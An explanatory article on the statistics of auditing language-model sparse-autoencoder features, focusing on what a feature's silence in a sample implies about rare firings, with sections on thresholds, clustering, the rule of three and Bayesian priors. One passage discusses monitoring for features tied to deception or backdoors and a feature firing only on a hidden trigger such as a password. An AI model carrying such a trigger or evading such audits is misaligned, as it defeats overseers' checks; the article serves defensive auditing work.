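# Sampling limits on ruling out rare activations of an unlabeled network feature

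## An unlabeled feature and the question of when it fires

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does from the numbers it computes internally. They often study features, which are directions or units inside the network whose activity on each piece of text can be expressed as a single number. Researchers can describe many features in a phrase, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge", after looking at the texts that activate them. Other features have no known description, and some of those never activate on the texts available. An auditor checking whether a network is safe to deploy may therefore find a feature whose meaning is unknown and which stayed inactive on a finite set of texts. How much can be concluded from this about other texts depends partly on statistics and partly on what the network can compute.

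### From activations to features

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer alters the lists and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation vector. Because of the mixing, the vector for "bank" differs between a text about rivers and a text about loans.

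Reading the positions in this list one at a time works badly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper analyzes directions instead. A direction is a list of numbers as long as the activation vector, and the vector may point along it strongly, weakly or not at all. A space with a few thousand dimensions has room for far more than a few thousand nearly perpendicular directions, so a network could in principle represent more concepts than it has units. The claim that networks do represent concepts this way is a well-supported hypothesis.

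The usual tool for finding the directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ contributes to the sum, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the feature's activation, the amount of that direction in the mix. The SAE computes the activation as follows:

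$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

The list $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the feature's encoder direction. The SAE multiplies it by the activation vector entry by entry and sums the products (the dot product), then adds the bias $b_i$ to get the pre-activation. Finally, ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves other values unchanged.

Suppose activation vectors had only three numbers, and a feature had the encoder direction (0.5, 1, 0.5) and a bias of −2. At a token with the activation vector (3, 0, 4), the dot product is 1.5 + 0 + 2 = 3.5. Adding the bias gives a pre-activation of 1.5, so the activation is also 1.5 and the feature is on. At a token with the vector (2, −1, 3), the dot product is 1 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5, the pre-activation is −0.5, and the activation is zero. A third token, with the vector (−4, −1, 0), has a pre-activation of −5 and an activation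 of zero. The activations at the second and third tokens are identical, so they don't show that the second token came much closer to turning the feature on.

A feature fires when its activation exceeds a threshold that the auditor fixed before the audit; the simplest choice is zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used SAEs with the TopK rule instead of ReLU. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values at each token and sets the others to zero. Under that rule, the feature in the example could have a pre-activation of 1.5 and still be off if $k$ other features had larger values. Under either rule, a high activation corresponds to an activation vector that points the same way as the encoder direction, as *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) notes.

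A feature is normally inactive. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The smallest SAE had 1,048,576 features, and fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. If activations were spread evenly across the features, each would be active on fewer than 3 tokens in 10,000. The actual spread is far from even, and some features are active much less often than the average.

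### What a label is good for

A label is a natural-language description of what makes a feature fire. The standard method for producing one starts from texts on which the feature has already fired. For example, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a language model ten documents that activate the feature, with the active tokens marked, and ten that do not, and asks for a description that separates them. This method cannot label a feature that has never fired, because there are no activating documents to show the model.

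A label is useful to an auditor because it suggests what to try next. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in a short Python program. It also fired on similar bugs they wrote in C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence about walking directions. It fired again on division by zero. After a handful of such trials, they had revised their guess from "Python typo" to "errors in code". Each trial was informative because their current guess predicted its outcome.

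Automatically generated labels are much less dependable than that one. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested labels by having a language model write texts to fit them and measuring how often those texts made the feature fire. At two layers of Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, the default labels on Neuronpedia (a public website that hosts SAE features) succeeded about 21% and 28% of the time. Labels from the explainer that He and colleagues trained for the task reached 46% and 54.5%. The default label for one feature described coding syntax and web development, and a text about an HTML button, written to fit that label, produced an activation of exactly 0. A second label named the Dart programming language and its core library, and a text written to fit it produced an activation of 135.54. The highest activation previously recorded for the feature was 80.589, so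 the recorded maximum was not an upper bound, even though the feature fires regularly.

It seems right, then, to treat a label as a hypothesis. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) repeats this advice from earlier work and raises the more basic problem that there is no principled reason why the features an SAE finds should make sense to people. A label can also name the right topic but be too broad. Templeton and colleagues suspect that many features respond to something more specific than their visualizations reveal. If so, a text can match the label without activating the feature.

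Even a poor hypothesis about when a feature fires helps an auditor choose what to test. Given the label "errors in code", an auditor can write a thousand broken programs and check whether the feature stays off on the inputs most likely to activate it. Without a label, the auditor has no reason to prefer one text to another and must rely on whatever the corpus contains.

Features without a usable label are common. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to sort all 16,384 features of an SAE for one layer of Gemma-2-9B. The experts put 45 to 51% of them in the category "well-explained" and about 43 to 46% in "noisy activation", meaning that the examples on which the feature fires share no coherent pattern. These figures are rough because each expert gave a final category by hand to only about a hundred features, and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest,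 not very accurately. The noisy features do fire, however, and the experts had twenty examples of each to examine. An auditor has no such examples for an unlabeled feature that has not fired.

Researchers can also label a feature from its effect on the output. The direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ that a feature adds to the sum affects which tokens the model will produce next, and researchers can compute which ones it favors without ever seeing the feature fire. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, wrote labels from those tokens and compared them by hand with labels from activating texts, for 100 features whose labels of both kinds had passed their tests. The two labels agreed closely for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. A feature's effect on the output is therefore an unreliable clue to what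 activates it.

### Feature F

In a hypothetical case, an auditor has a language model and an SAE with 1,000,000 features, trained on one of the model's layers. The audit set has 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, or ten million tokens in all. The auditor runs every document through the model, computes every feature at every token, and finds that one feature, F, never fires. The output tokens that F would make more likely form no readable pattern either, so F has no label. The auditor has F's encoder direction and bias, and its pre-activation at each of the ten million tokens.

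Such a feature would not be unusual. Templeton and colleagues checked their dictionaries over a sample of the same size, ten million tokens. In the dictionary with 1,048,576 features, about 2%, or roughly 21,000, were never active. They called these features "dead", although the check showed only that the features were inactive on that sample.

There are three things one might say about F, and in conversation they slide into one another easily:

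1. F did not fire in the sample.
2. F fires rarely on inputs of this kind.
3. F cannot fire.

The three statements are called silence, rarity and impossibility here. Let $a_F(x)$ be the highest activation of F in document $x$, and let $t$ be the threshold above which F counts as firing. Silence is the statement that $a_F(x_j) \le t$ for each of the 10,000 documents $x_1, \dots, x_{10{,}000}$ in the audit set. It describes a finished computation, and anyone with the same files can check it.

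Rarity is a statement about a source of documents, the audit distribution $D$, from which the auditor drew the sample:

$$P_{x \sim D}\big(a_F(x) > t\big) \le \varepsilon$$

In words, the chance that a fresh document from $D$ makes F fire is at most some small number $\varepsilon$. The claim has no definite meaning until both $D$ and $\varepsilon$ are specified. A feature for Arabic script would almost never fire on English web pages but would fire constantly on Egyptian newspapers, so "it fires rarely" is neither true nor false unless the source is named.

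Impossibility means that $a_F(x) \le t$ for every document $x$ in a stated domain, such as every text of up to 1,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{1000}$ texts of exactly 1,000 tokens, a number with about 4,700 digits, so running the model on all of them is infeasible. The SAE's arithmetic alone cannot establish impossibility either, because for any nonzero encoder direction, some vector of model activations would push the pre-activation over the threshold. Impossibility depends on whether any text in the domain leads the model to produce such a vector.

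Impossibility implies rarity and silence, provided the domain covers the audit distribution, but silence doesn't imply either of the other claims. A single text that makes F fire would refute impossibility, but rarity could still be true, since $D$ might almost never produce a text like it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed that features that are silent on a text corpus can still fire. They took 1,850 SAE features of the model Gemma-2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as dead, and for each one they built 1,600 prompts from the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses in the output. The prompts activated 62% of the features that read the model's residual stream (the running vector to which every layer adds its results) and 9.1% of those that read the output of its MLP blocks, one of the components inside each layer. Most of the features that fired did so on a prompt of just two tokens, the marker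 that opens every input and one ordinary token. The experiment is only weak evidence that the remaining features cannot fire, because it added just 1,600 prompts per feature to the inputs already tested.

We should also expect many features in a large dictionary to fire rarely, but still sometimes. Templeton and colleagues found that an SAE is more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency in the training data reaches roughly one over the number of live features. With a million live features, that is about one mention per million tokens. Some rarer concepts also get features, and ten million tokens of audit text may not mention them.

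### Why silence is not enough for an audit

F did not fire on any of the auditor's 10,000 documents, but the auditor needs stronger evidence because the decision concerns texts the model has not yet processed. Bricken and colleagues list monitoring a network for the activation of a specific feature among the uses of a good dictionary, and the dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues contain features related to deception, backdoors in code and dangerous biology. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of such a feature, since a model can represent the idea of lying without lying. Nobody knows whether F is a feature of this kind. It may be a leftover of SAE training with no function, or it may be trigger-dependent, firing only under a specific, rare condition such as a password in the input. The auditor cannot distinguish these two possibilities using the 10,000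 documents.

Which stronger claim the auditor needs depends on who will choose the inputs. If the deployed model will receive texts much like the audit set, and nobody is trying to set F off, showing that F fires rarely may be enough, as long as $\varepsilon$ is small enough for the volume of use. A feature that fires on one document in a million will fire about a hundred times in a hundred million documents. If somebody may be looking for an input that sets F off, a low firing rate on $D$ gives little assurance, because that person does not draw texts at random from $D$. The auditor would then need to show that F cannot fire, or at least have good evidence that such an input is very hard to find.

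If F fires on none of the sampled documents, the upper bound on how often it fires is roughly three divided by the number of independent samples. This bound applies only to inputs like those sampled. To learn more, the auditor can search directly for an input that makes F fire, sample from a source where F fires more often and correct for the difference, extrapolate from how close F's pre-activations came to the threshold, or compute limits from the network's weights.

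## Deciding what counts as one firing and one trial

To apply the rule of three, the auditor needs a count of zero firings in some number $n$ of independent trials. A record of F's activations doesn't give either count directly, because the auditor must first decide how large an activation must be to count as a firing and how much text makes up one trial. The second decision alone can change the bound on F's firing rate by a factor of a thousand.

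### The threshold

Templeton and colleagues used the simplest threshold, zero, and so does *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data whose true features are known. Zero is also the strictest threshold for calling a feature silent, because a feature that never rises above zero never rises above any higher threshold.

A higher threshold can exclude noise. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, point out that a feature's pre-activation can be slightly positive at tokens where the feature isn't really present, and ReLU lets those values through. Their JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate positive threshold for each feature and output zero unless the pre-activation exceeds it. The exact threshold probably matters more in some models than in others. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examined features that had been active and then dropped out. In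 SAEs for Gemma models, many of these features kept pre-activations near zero, where a small change in the threshold could make them active again. In Mistral-7B, almost all had clearly negative pre-activations.

A threshold above zero also needs units. Shrinking a feature's encoder weights and bias, then lengthening its direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ to compensate, leaves the output of a ReLU SAE unchanged. An activation of 0.5 in one SAE may therefore be 5 in an equivalent one, although an activation of zero stays zero. Templeton and colleagues remove this ambiguity by multiplying each activation by the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$.

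Fixing the threshold before the audit matters because an auditor could otherwise make any feature count as silent by moving the threshold just above its highest recorded value. The bound would then apply only to firings stronger than any yet seen, which are rarely the ones the auditor wanted to rule out.

TopK SAEs have no fixed threshold, so a feature may never fire only because $k$ others were always stronger. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) give this as a reason for replacing the rule after training in *Llama Scope*, a set of 256 SAEs for the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B. They apply a fixed threshold, chosen so that $k$ features fire per token on average, and report nearly identical sparsity and reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction with a fixed threshold was no worse than with TopK when the threshold left fewer features on than in training, but was worse when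 it left more on. Both comparisons average over thousands of features, so they don't show that a given rare feature still fires on the same tokens. An auditor with a TopK SAE should count firings under the rule that the deployed system will use, and separately record how often F's pre-activation was positive but not in the top $k$.

Some tokens may not be counted. Rajamanoharan and colleagues leave out the markers for padding and for the start and end of a text. This makes sense when measuring typical behavior, but it leaves the auditor with no evidence about F at those positions. The omission could matter, because most of the supposedly dead features that Gur-Arieh and colleagues revived fired on a prompt made up of the start-of-text marker and one ordinary token.

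### Tokens, documents and the number of trials

F was silent on ten million tokens. If each token were an independent trial, the 95% upper bound on F's firing rate would be 3 in 10 million. But tokens from the same document aren't independent, because they share a topic, a language and an author, and each activation vector already contains information from earlier tokens. He, Shu and colleagues repeat Bricken and colleagues' finding that activations at different positions in a document tend to be highly correlated, and they shuffle activations during training for that reason. Shuffling changes the order in which the SAE sees the tokens but doesn't add documents.

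A feature might fire on every token of one document in 10,000 and on nothing else. Its firing rate would be 1 in 10,000 tokens, more than 300 times the bound just computed. If tokens were independent, ten million of them would produce about a thousand firings, and seeing none would be practically impossible. But the auditor's tokens come from only 10,000 documents, and the chance that none of those documents activates the feature is $(1 - 1/10{,}000)^{10{,}000}$, or about 37%.

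The document is the safer unit. If the auditor drew the 10,000 documents independently, each one is a trial, and it counts as a firing when F fires on at least one of its tokens. The 95% bound is then 3 in 10,000 documents.

To turn this into a bound per token, the auditor needs to know what fraction of tokens F fires on in documents where it fires at all. If F fires on one token in a thousand in those documents, the bound per token is 3 in 10,000,000, the same as the naive figure. If it fires on every token, the bound is 3 in 10,000. Without knowledge of F, only the larger bound is safe. Keeping one random token from each document gives the same bound, because it leaves 10,000 independent tokens with no clustering.

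Survey statisticians express the same loss as a design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the formula and credits it to Kish:

$$\mathrm{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1)$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average number of observations per cluster (1,000 tokens per document), and $\rho$ is the correlation between two observations from the same cluster. The effective number of trials is the total number of tokens divided by the design effect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the clustered standard error, which corrects for the same problem, as a "sliding scale" between counting each cluster as a single observation and counting every observation in full.

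For a rare feature, the formula has a simple reading. Suppose the feature fires on $m$ tokens in each document where it fires at all. Given one firing token, the chance that another token from the same document also fires is $(m-1)/999$. When firings are rare overall, this is almost exactly $\rho$. The design effect is then $1 + (m-1) = m$, the number of firing tokens per firing document. For the audit of F, this gives:

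| Firing tokens per firing document | $\rho$ | Effective trials | 95% bound per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10,000,000 | 3 in 10,000,000 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 0.099 | 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |

A correlation of 0.009 looks negligible, and it still costs nine tenths of the sample.

The auditor can't tell which row applies to F, because F's record is ten million zeros. The usual corrections for clustering have the same problem. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, computes uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole clusters, but no resample of a silent feature would contain a firing, so the interval would run from zero to zero. For small samples, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) prefers a Bayesian model that includes the clusters. For F, that model's estimate of the clustering would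 come from the prior. The auditor could estimate $m$ from other features in the dictionary, but F may differ from them.

Counting clustered observations as independent is an old mistake, which *GYROval* traces to Hurlbert under the name "pseudoreplication". *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives an example from its own data, in which 5,200 judged model outputs came from only 8 distinct prompts. Treating the outputs as independent would have narrowed the interval without changing the estimate, which makes the error hard to notice. It is even harder to notice when a feature never fires in the sample, because the estimate is zero under every choice of unit and only the upper bound on the firing rate changes.

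### Duplicates and larger clusters

A document can also be too small a unit, depending on how the auditor collected the texts. If somebody picked 200 software repositories at random and took 50 files from each, the audit set has 10,000 files but only 200 independent draws. Without further assumptions, the bound is 3 in 200 repositories, or 1.5%. Chat logs that share a long system prompt raise the same problem, as do agent transcripts from repeated attempts at one task. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* groups each prompt with its paraphrases and with every output generated from any of them. An auditor can group near-duplicates the same way.

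Exact duplicates can count as separate trials. Suppose a corpus contains many copies of a license notice, and the auditor draws it twice while sampling documents independently. The second run through the same model gives the same activations, so the auditor learns nothing more about that text, but both draws are valid trials because the bound concerns how often a random draw makes F fire, and the notice is common in that corpus. Duplicates are a problem when the collection procedure creates them, for example when a script saves the same page each time it visits a site.

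Removing duplicates changes the question too. A feature that responds to license notices might fire on one document in a hundred in the raw corpus and one in a million after deduplication. An upper bound on the firing rate in the deduplicated corpus may not hold in the raw one.

### Naming the audit distribution

"Web text" is too vague to define a probability. C4 is better because it is a named public corpus that another team can sample again. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) measured how often the features of its own TopK SAEs fire on 100 million C4 tokens. He, Shu and colleagues sampled SlimPajama, a deduplicated public corpus, and kept the proportions of its parts, which include web pages, code, books and scientific papers. Those proportions are part of the definition, because halving the share of code would make a feature for code fire far less often. Their comparison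 of earlier work lists the text used to train SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 as proprietary, so outsiders couldn't repeat a count made on it.

The length of the text matters as much as its source. He, Shu and colleagues cut each training document to 1,024 tokens. Gao and colleagues used 64-token contexts, which they say may be too short for the most interesting behavior of GPT-4. A feature that fires only after 500 tokens of conversation can't fire in a 64-token context, however many contexts the auditor runs.

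For chat logs, the specification has to cover the collection, the period and the formatting of turns. He, Shu and colleagues ran the instruction-tuned version of Llama on 4,000 chat histories from WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations. An agent transcript also depends on the tasks, the available tools and the software that connects the model to those tools.

An auditor can easily resample text from a generative model if they record the exact model version, prompts, sampling settings and maximum length. The number of trials depends on what the prompts represent. If the audit distribution is defined as the outputs to 50 specific prompts, 10,000 outputs from those prompts can count as 10,000 independent trials. If the 50 prompts stand for a larger population of prompts, there are only 50 trials. Either definition is legitimate, but a bound based on the first applies only to those 50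 prompts.

### How published work counts

Most published counts of silent features are meant to check whether SAE training went well. The unit of counting hardly matters for that purpose, but it does matter when an auditor reuses the counts.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues collected firing statistics on 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, a total of 10.24 million tokens, which is almost exactly the size of the audit set for F. They call a feature dead if it fires on fewer than one in $10^7$ tokens. The paper describes a single sample for its firing frequencies, so the criterion appears to refer to these same tokens. One firing in that sample is a frequency of 0.98 in $10^7$, so a feature that fired once still counted as dead, unless the excluded special tokens numbered more than 240,000.

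The criterion describes how often a feature fires in the sample, which is too small to establish the same rate for the source. For a feature with no firings, the 95% bound is 3 in 10,000 sequences, provided the sequences came from separate documents. Per token, that is between 2.9 in $10^7$ and 3 in $10^4$. Even the lower figure is about three times the stated cut-off of one in $10^7$. Showing with 95% confidence that a silent feature fires less often than the cut-off would require 30 million independent tokens, or about 29,300 sequences if each firing sequence contains one firing token. With no assumption about clustering, it would require 30 million sequences.

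He, Shu and colleagues use a much shorter window. They count a feature as inactive if it doesn't fire once in 100,000 tokens, and they regard about 10% of such features as satisfactory. If the tokens come from full-length documents of 1,024 tokens, the window covers about 98 documents, and the absence of any firing supports an upper bound of roughly 3% of documents. If the tokens have been shuffled so that each comes from a different document, the bound is 3 in 100,000 tokens. He, Shu and colleagues say the inactive group includes "ultra-rare features" as well as training failures, and they don't claim that these features are dead. A feature that fires independently on one token in a million would go unseen in such a window 90% of the time.

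Other papers choose windows between these two or equal to the longer one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) uses a million tokens, and Gao and colleagues follow Templeton and colleagues in using ten million. With contexts of 64 tokens, ten million tokens make 156,250 contexts, so observing no firings would support a bound of about 2 in 100,000 contexts if each came from a different document. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) checks the preceding ten million tokens at intervals throughout training. The SAE's weights change during that window, so a count of zero covers a series of slightly different features, and an auditor needs a count made with the final weights.

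### Signs of a badly chosen unit

One warning sign is a trial count that grows without new text. If cutting each document into ten pieces turns 10,000 trials into 100,000 and makes the bound ten times smaller, the improvement comes only from how the text was divided.

The auditor can't use F itself to check for clustering, but can use the other 999,999 features. Suppose one of them fired 500 times in the audit set. If tokens were independent, those firings would fall in about 488 different documents. If they fall in only 12, the token is the wrong unit for that feature, and the auditor has no grounds for assuming that F is different. The auditor can make the same comparison with documents grouped by website, repository or prompt.

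A more direct test uses a second, much larger sample from the same source. The auditor selects the features that fire there at a rate above $3/n$ per trial, where $n$ is the number of trials claimed for the audit set. If the trials are independent, fewer than about 5% of those features should be silent in the audit set. If 30% are silent, the claimed $n$ is too large and the auditor is too confident in the bound on F.

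## The upper bound when no firing has been seen

Suppose F fires on a fraction $p$ of the documents in the audit distribution. One randomly drawn document leaves F silent with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent documents all leave it silent with probability $(1-p)^n$. The larger $p$ is, the less likely a completely silent audit becomes. The upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

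$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 10,000 documents, this gives 0.00029953. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -2.996$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. This is the rule of three, and for F it gives 3 in 10,000. The shortcut is always slightly too high, so it never understates the bound. With 30 documents, it gives 0.100 when the exact figure is 0.095. For 99% confidence, replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives $4.6/n$, or 4.6 in 10,000.

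Doctors have used the rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who read about a complication rate of zero or who have not yet had a serious complication in their own patients.

Statistical software may print a slightly larger upper bound, about $3.7/n$. An ordinary 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, but with zero events the lower end is already at zero, so the interval gives 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains. The textbook formula, the observed rate plus or minus two standard errors, fails because the estimated standard error is also zero. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, trace the rule of three to the one-sided form of the exact Clopper–Pearson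 method and show that no other popular non-Bayesian method leads to it.

### What 95% confidence means

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain the classical meaning for self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. If the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of a test with no failures would be at most 5%. Similarly, if F fired on more than 3 documents in 10,000, there would be at most a 5% chance of seeing no firings in the audit.

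The probability that F fires on fewer than 3 documents in 10,000 need not be 95%, because it depends on what the auditor knows about the dictionary as well as on the audit. Suppose 1,000 features in a dictionary each fire on 4 documents in 10,000 and all the others fire constantly. About 18 of the 1,000 will be silent in an audit of 10,000 documents, and the bound will be false for all 18. In a dictionary with thousands of dead features and few rare ones, the bound will be true for nearly every silent feature. An auditor who saw only F's zeros could not tell which of these dictionaries F came from.

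### How many documents a bound requires

To rule out a firing probability of $\varepsilon$, the auditor needs about $3/\varepsilon$ documents in which the feature does not fire. The last column of the table assumes 1,000 tokens per document.

| Upper bound | Documents, no firings, 95% | Documents, no firings, 99% | Documents, one firing, 95% | Tokens for the first case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4,700 | 3 million |
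| $10^{-4}$ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 47,000 | 30 million |
| $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 470,000 | 300 million |
| $10^{-6}$ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million | 3 billion |
| $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 46 million | 47 million | 30 billion |
| $10^{-8}$ | 300 million | 460 million | 470 million | 300 billion |
| $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.7 billion | 3 trillion |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more documents for the same bound. Making the bound ten times smaller takes ten times as many documents at any confidence level.

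If F fires in a few documents, the same method gives a bound with a larger numerator. The number of firing documents in a large sample follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare independent events. If the expected count is $\lambda$, the chance of at most one firing document is $e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda)$, which equals 0.05 when $\lambda = 4.74$. The upper bound is therefore $4.74/n$ after one firing, $6.30/n$ after two, and $7.75/n$ after three. One firing in 10,000 documents would raise the bound on F only from 3.0 to 4.7 in 10,000. It would also prove that F can fire and give the auditor a text to study, which might be worth more than the lost precision.

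The auditor has to fix the sample size in advance, for the same reason as the threshold. Suppose an auditor wants to show that F fires on fewer than 1 document in 10,000 and plans for 30,000 documents. F fires once, so the auditor adds 17,400 more to reach the figure in the one-firing column, and F does not fire on any of those. A feature with a true rate of 1 document in 10,000 would pass this two-stage procedure 7.6% of the time (5.0% at the first stage and 2.6% at the second). To allow for a second stage, the auditor has to plan for it and use larger numerators.

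### Why counting firings cannot give a smaller bound

If a feature is silent on all $n$ sampled documents, the smallest valid 95% upper bound on its firing probability is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is about 3 in 10,000 when $n$ is 10,000. Suppose a rule gave 1 in 10,000 instead. A feature that fires on 2 documents in 10,000 has a 13.5% chance of being silent on the whole sample, and the bound would be false each time that happened, so the rule's error rate would be above 5%. Any rule that gives a bound below $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ fails for the same reason, because a feature with a firing probability between the two numbers is silent more than 5% of the time.

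A feature that fires on 1 document in 1,000 has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being silent on all 10,000 documents, so the audit practically excludes that rate. The chance of silence is 37% for a feature that fires on 1 document in 10,000, 99% for one that fires on 1 in a million, and 100% for a dead feature. Silence is therefore only 1.01 times as likely if F is dead as it is if F fires on 1 document in a million, and anyone unsure between those two possibilities before the audit should be almost exactly as unsure afterwards.

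The limit applies to analyses that use only whether F fired in each document. Prior knowledge about F can lower the bound, but the result then depends on that knowledge.

### Bayesian bounds and the argument over priors

The auditor can use Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that F fires rarely, given that no firing has been seen. They start with a prior, a distribution over $p$ describing their beliefs before the audit. Multiplying the prior by $(1-p)^n$ and rescaling gives the posterior, which describes what they should believe after the audit.

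A uniform prior treats every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The posterior density is then $(n+1)(1-p)^n$, and 95% of it lies below $1 - 0.05^{1/(n+1)}$, or about $3/(n+1)$. For 10,000 documents, this is almost the same bound as the rule of three gives. An auditor who actually held the uniform prior could say there is a 95% chance that F's firing rate is below 3 in 10,000 documents.

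Hardly anyone would hold a uniform prior, though, because it gives an even chance that F fires in more than half of all documents, an odd assumption for a feature in a sparse dictionary. The Jeffreys prior, proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, is another common choice when nothing is known, and it puts more weight near 0 and 1. Its 95% bound for a silent feature is about $1.92/n$, a third lower than the bound from the uniform prior. Statisticians call such priors "noninformative" because they are meant to have little influence on the result. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002), show that they do influence it when the count is zero, since shifting the prior's weight toward 0 and 1 shrinks the bound toward zero on the same data.

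Statisticians draw different conclusions from this. Tuyl and colleagues defend the uniform prior as the best noninformative prior. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, found no acceptable treatment of zero counts in classical statistics and derived Bayesian limits from several priors. Winkler and colleagues would rather drop noninformative priors here and ask people what they know.

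Winkler and colleagues use the example of a contrast agent that radiologists inject before taking images. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 patients out of 10,000, and a new one has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the known risk of the old one. Winkler and colleagues instead suppose that somebody expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and is 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%. They fit a beta distribution, a standard family for unknown probabilities, to both judgments. After the 167 patients, the posterior mean is 0.022% and the 95% upper bound is 0.11%.

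That bound is sixteen times lower than the rule-of-three bound, and little of the improvement comes from the patient data. The fitted prior already implies a probability of about two thirds that the risk is below one in a million. Nobody stated that belief; it follows from fitting a beta distribution to two numbers, and a different family with the same mean and 95% point could imply something much less optimistic. Zhao and colleagues warn that a complete prior adds assumptions the assessor never made, and that with few or no failures the conclusion is very sensitive to them.

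Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, asks only for a partial belief, such as "with probability $\theta$, the rate is at most $r$". Among all priors that fit this belief, it uses the one least favorable to the claim. When there are no failures, the worst case puts probability $\theta$ at exactly $r$ and the remaining $1-\theta$ just above the bound $u$ that the assessor wants to establish. Bayes' theorem then gives:

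$$\Pr(p \le u \mid \text{no firings}) \;\ge\; \frac{\theta(1-r)^n}{\theta(1-r)^n + (1-\theta)(1-u)^n}$$

Say the auditor is 80% sure that F fires on at most 1 document in 100,000. After 10,000 documents with no firing, they can be at least 98.6% sure that it fires on at most 3 in 10,000, and 91% sure of at most 1 in 10,000. They can be only 82% sure of at most 2 in 100,000, barely more than the 80% they started with.

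The formula shows how much the result depends on the prior, but the auditor still has to justify the 80%. For engineered systems, Zhao and colleagues suggest checking how often similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of faults. Similarly, an auditor could take features from earlier dictionaries that did not fire on 10,000 documents, run them on a few million more, and count how many stayed below $r$. Setting $r$ to zero makes $\theta$ the prior probability that F is dead.

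### An upper bound is a poor best guess

The bound $3/n$ is a bad estimate of the actual rate because it is close to the highest rate compatible with the data. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose $2/(5n)$ as a point estimate, which for F is 4 in 100,000. This estimate is a nonzero number that people can compare with rates from other sources.

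It can also mislead. In one example from Quigley and colleagues, a hospital had two complications from 500 feeding tubes, a rate of 0.4%, then changed its procedure and had none from the next 125. The formula gives 0.32%, which they take as a sign that the change reduced the risk. But if the risk had stayed at 0.4%, there would still have been about a 61% chance of no complications in 125 insertions, and so of the same lower estimate.

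Using an upper bound as an estimate can go wrong in the other direction. If the bound is on a test's false-positive rate, it can understate the chance that a positive result is correct. Winkler and colleagues describe one author's newborn daughter, who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after the test had given roughly 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives a false-positive rate of at most 3 in 13,000. Using that bound as the rate, the chance that the child had the disorder is just under 2%. With a rate of 1 in 14,000, the average of the posterior they formed after talking to medical experts, the chance is 5.3%.

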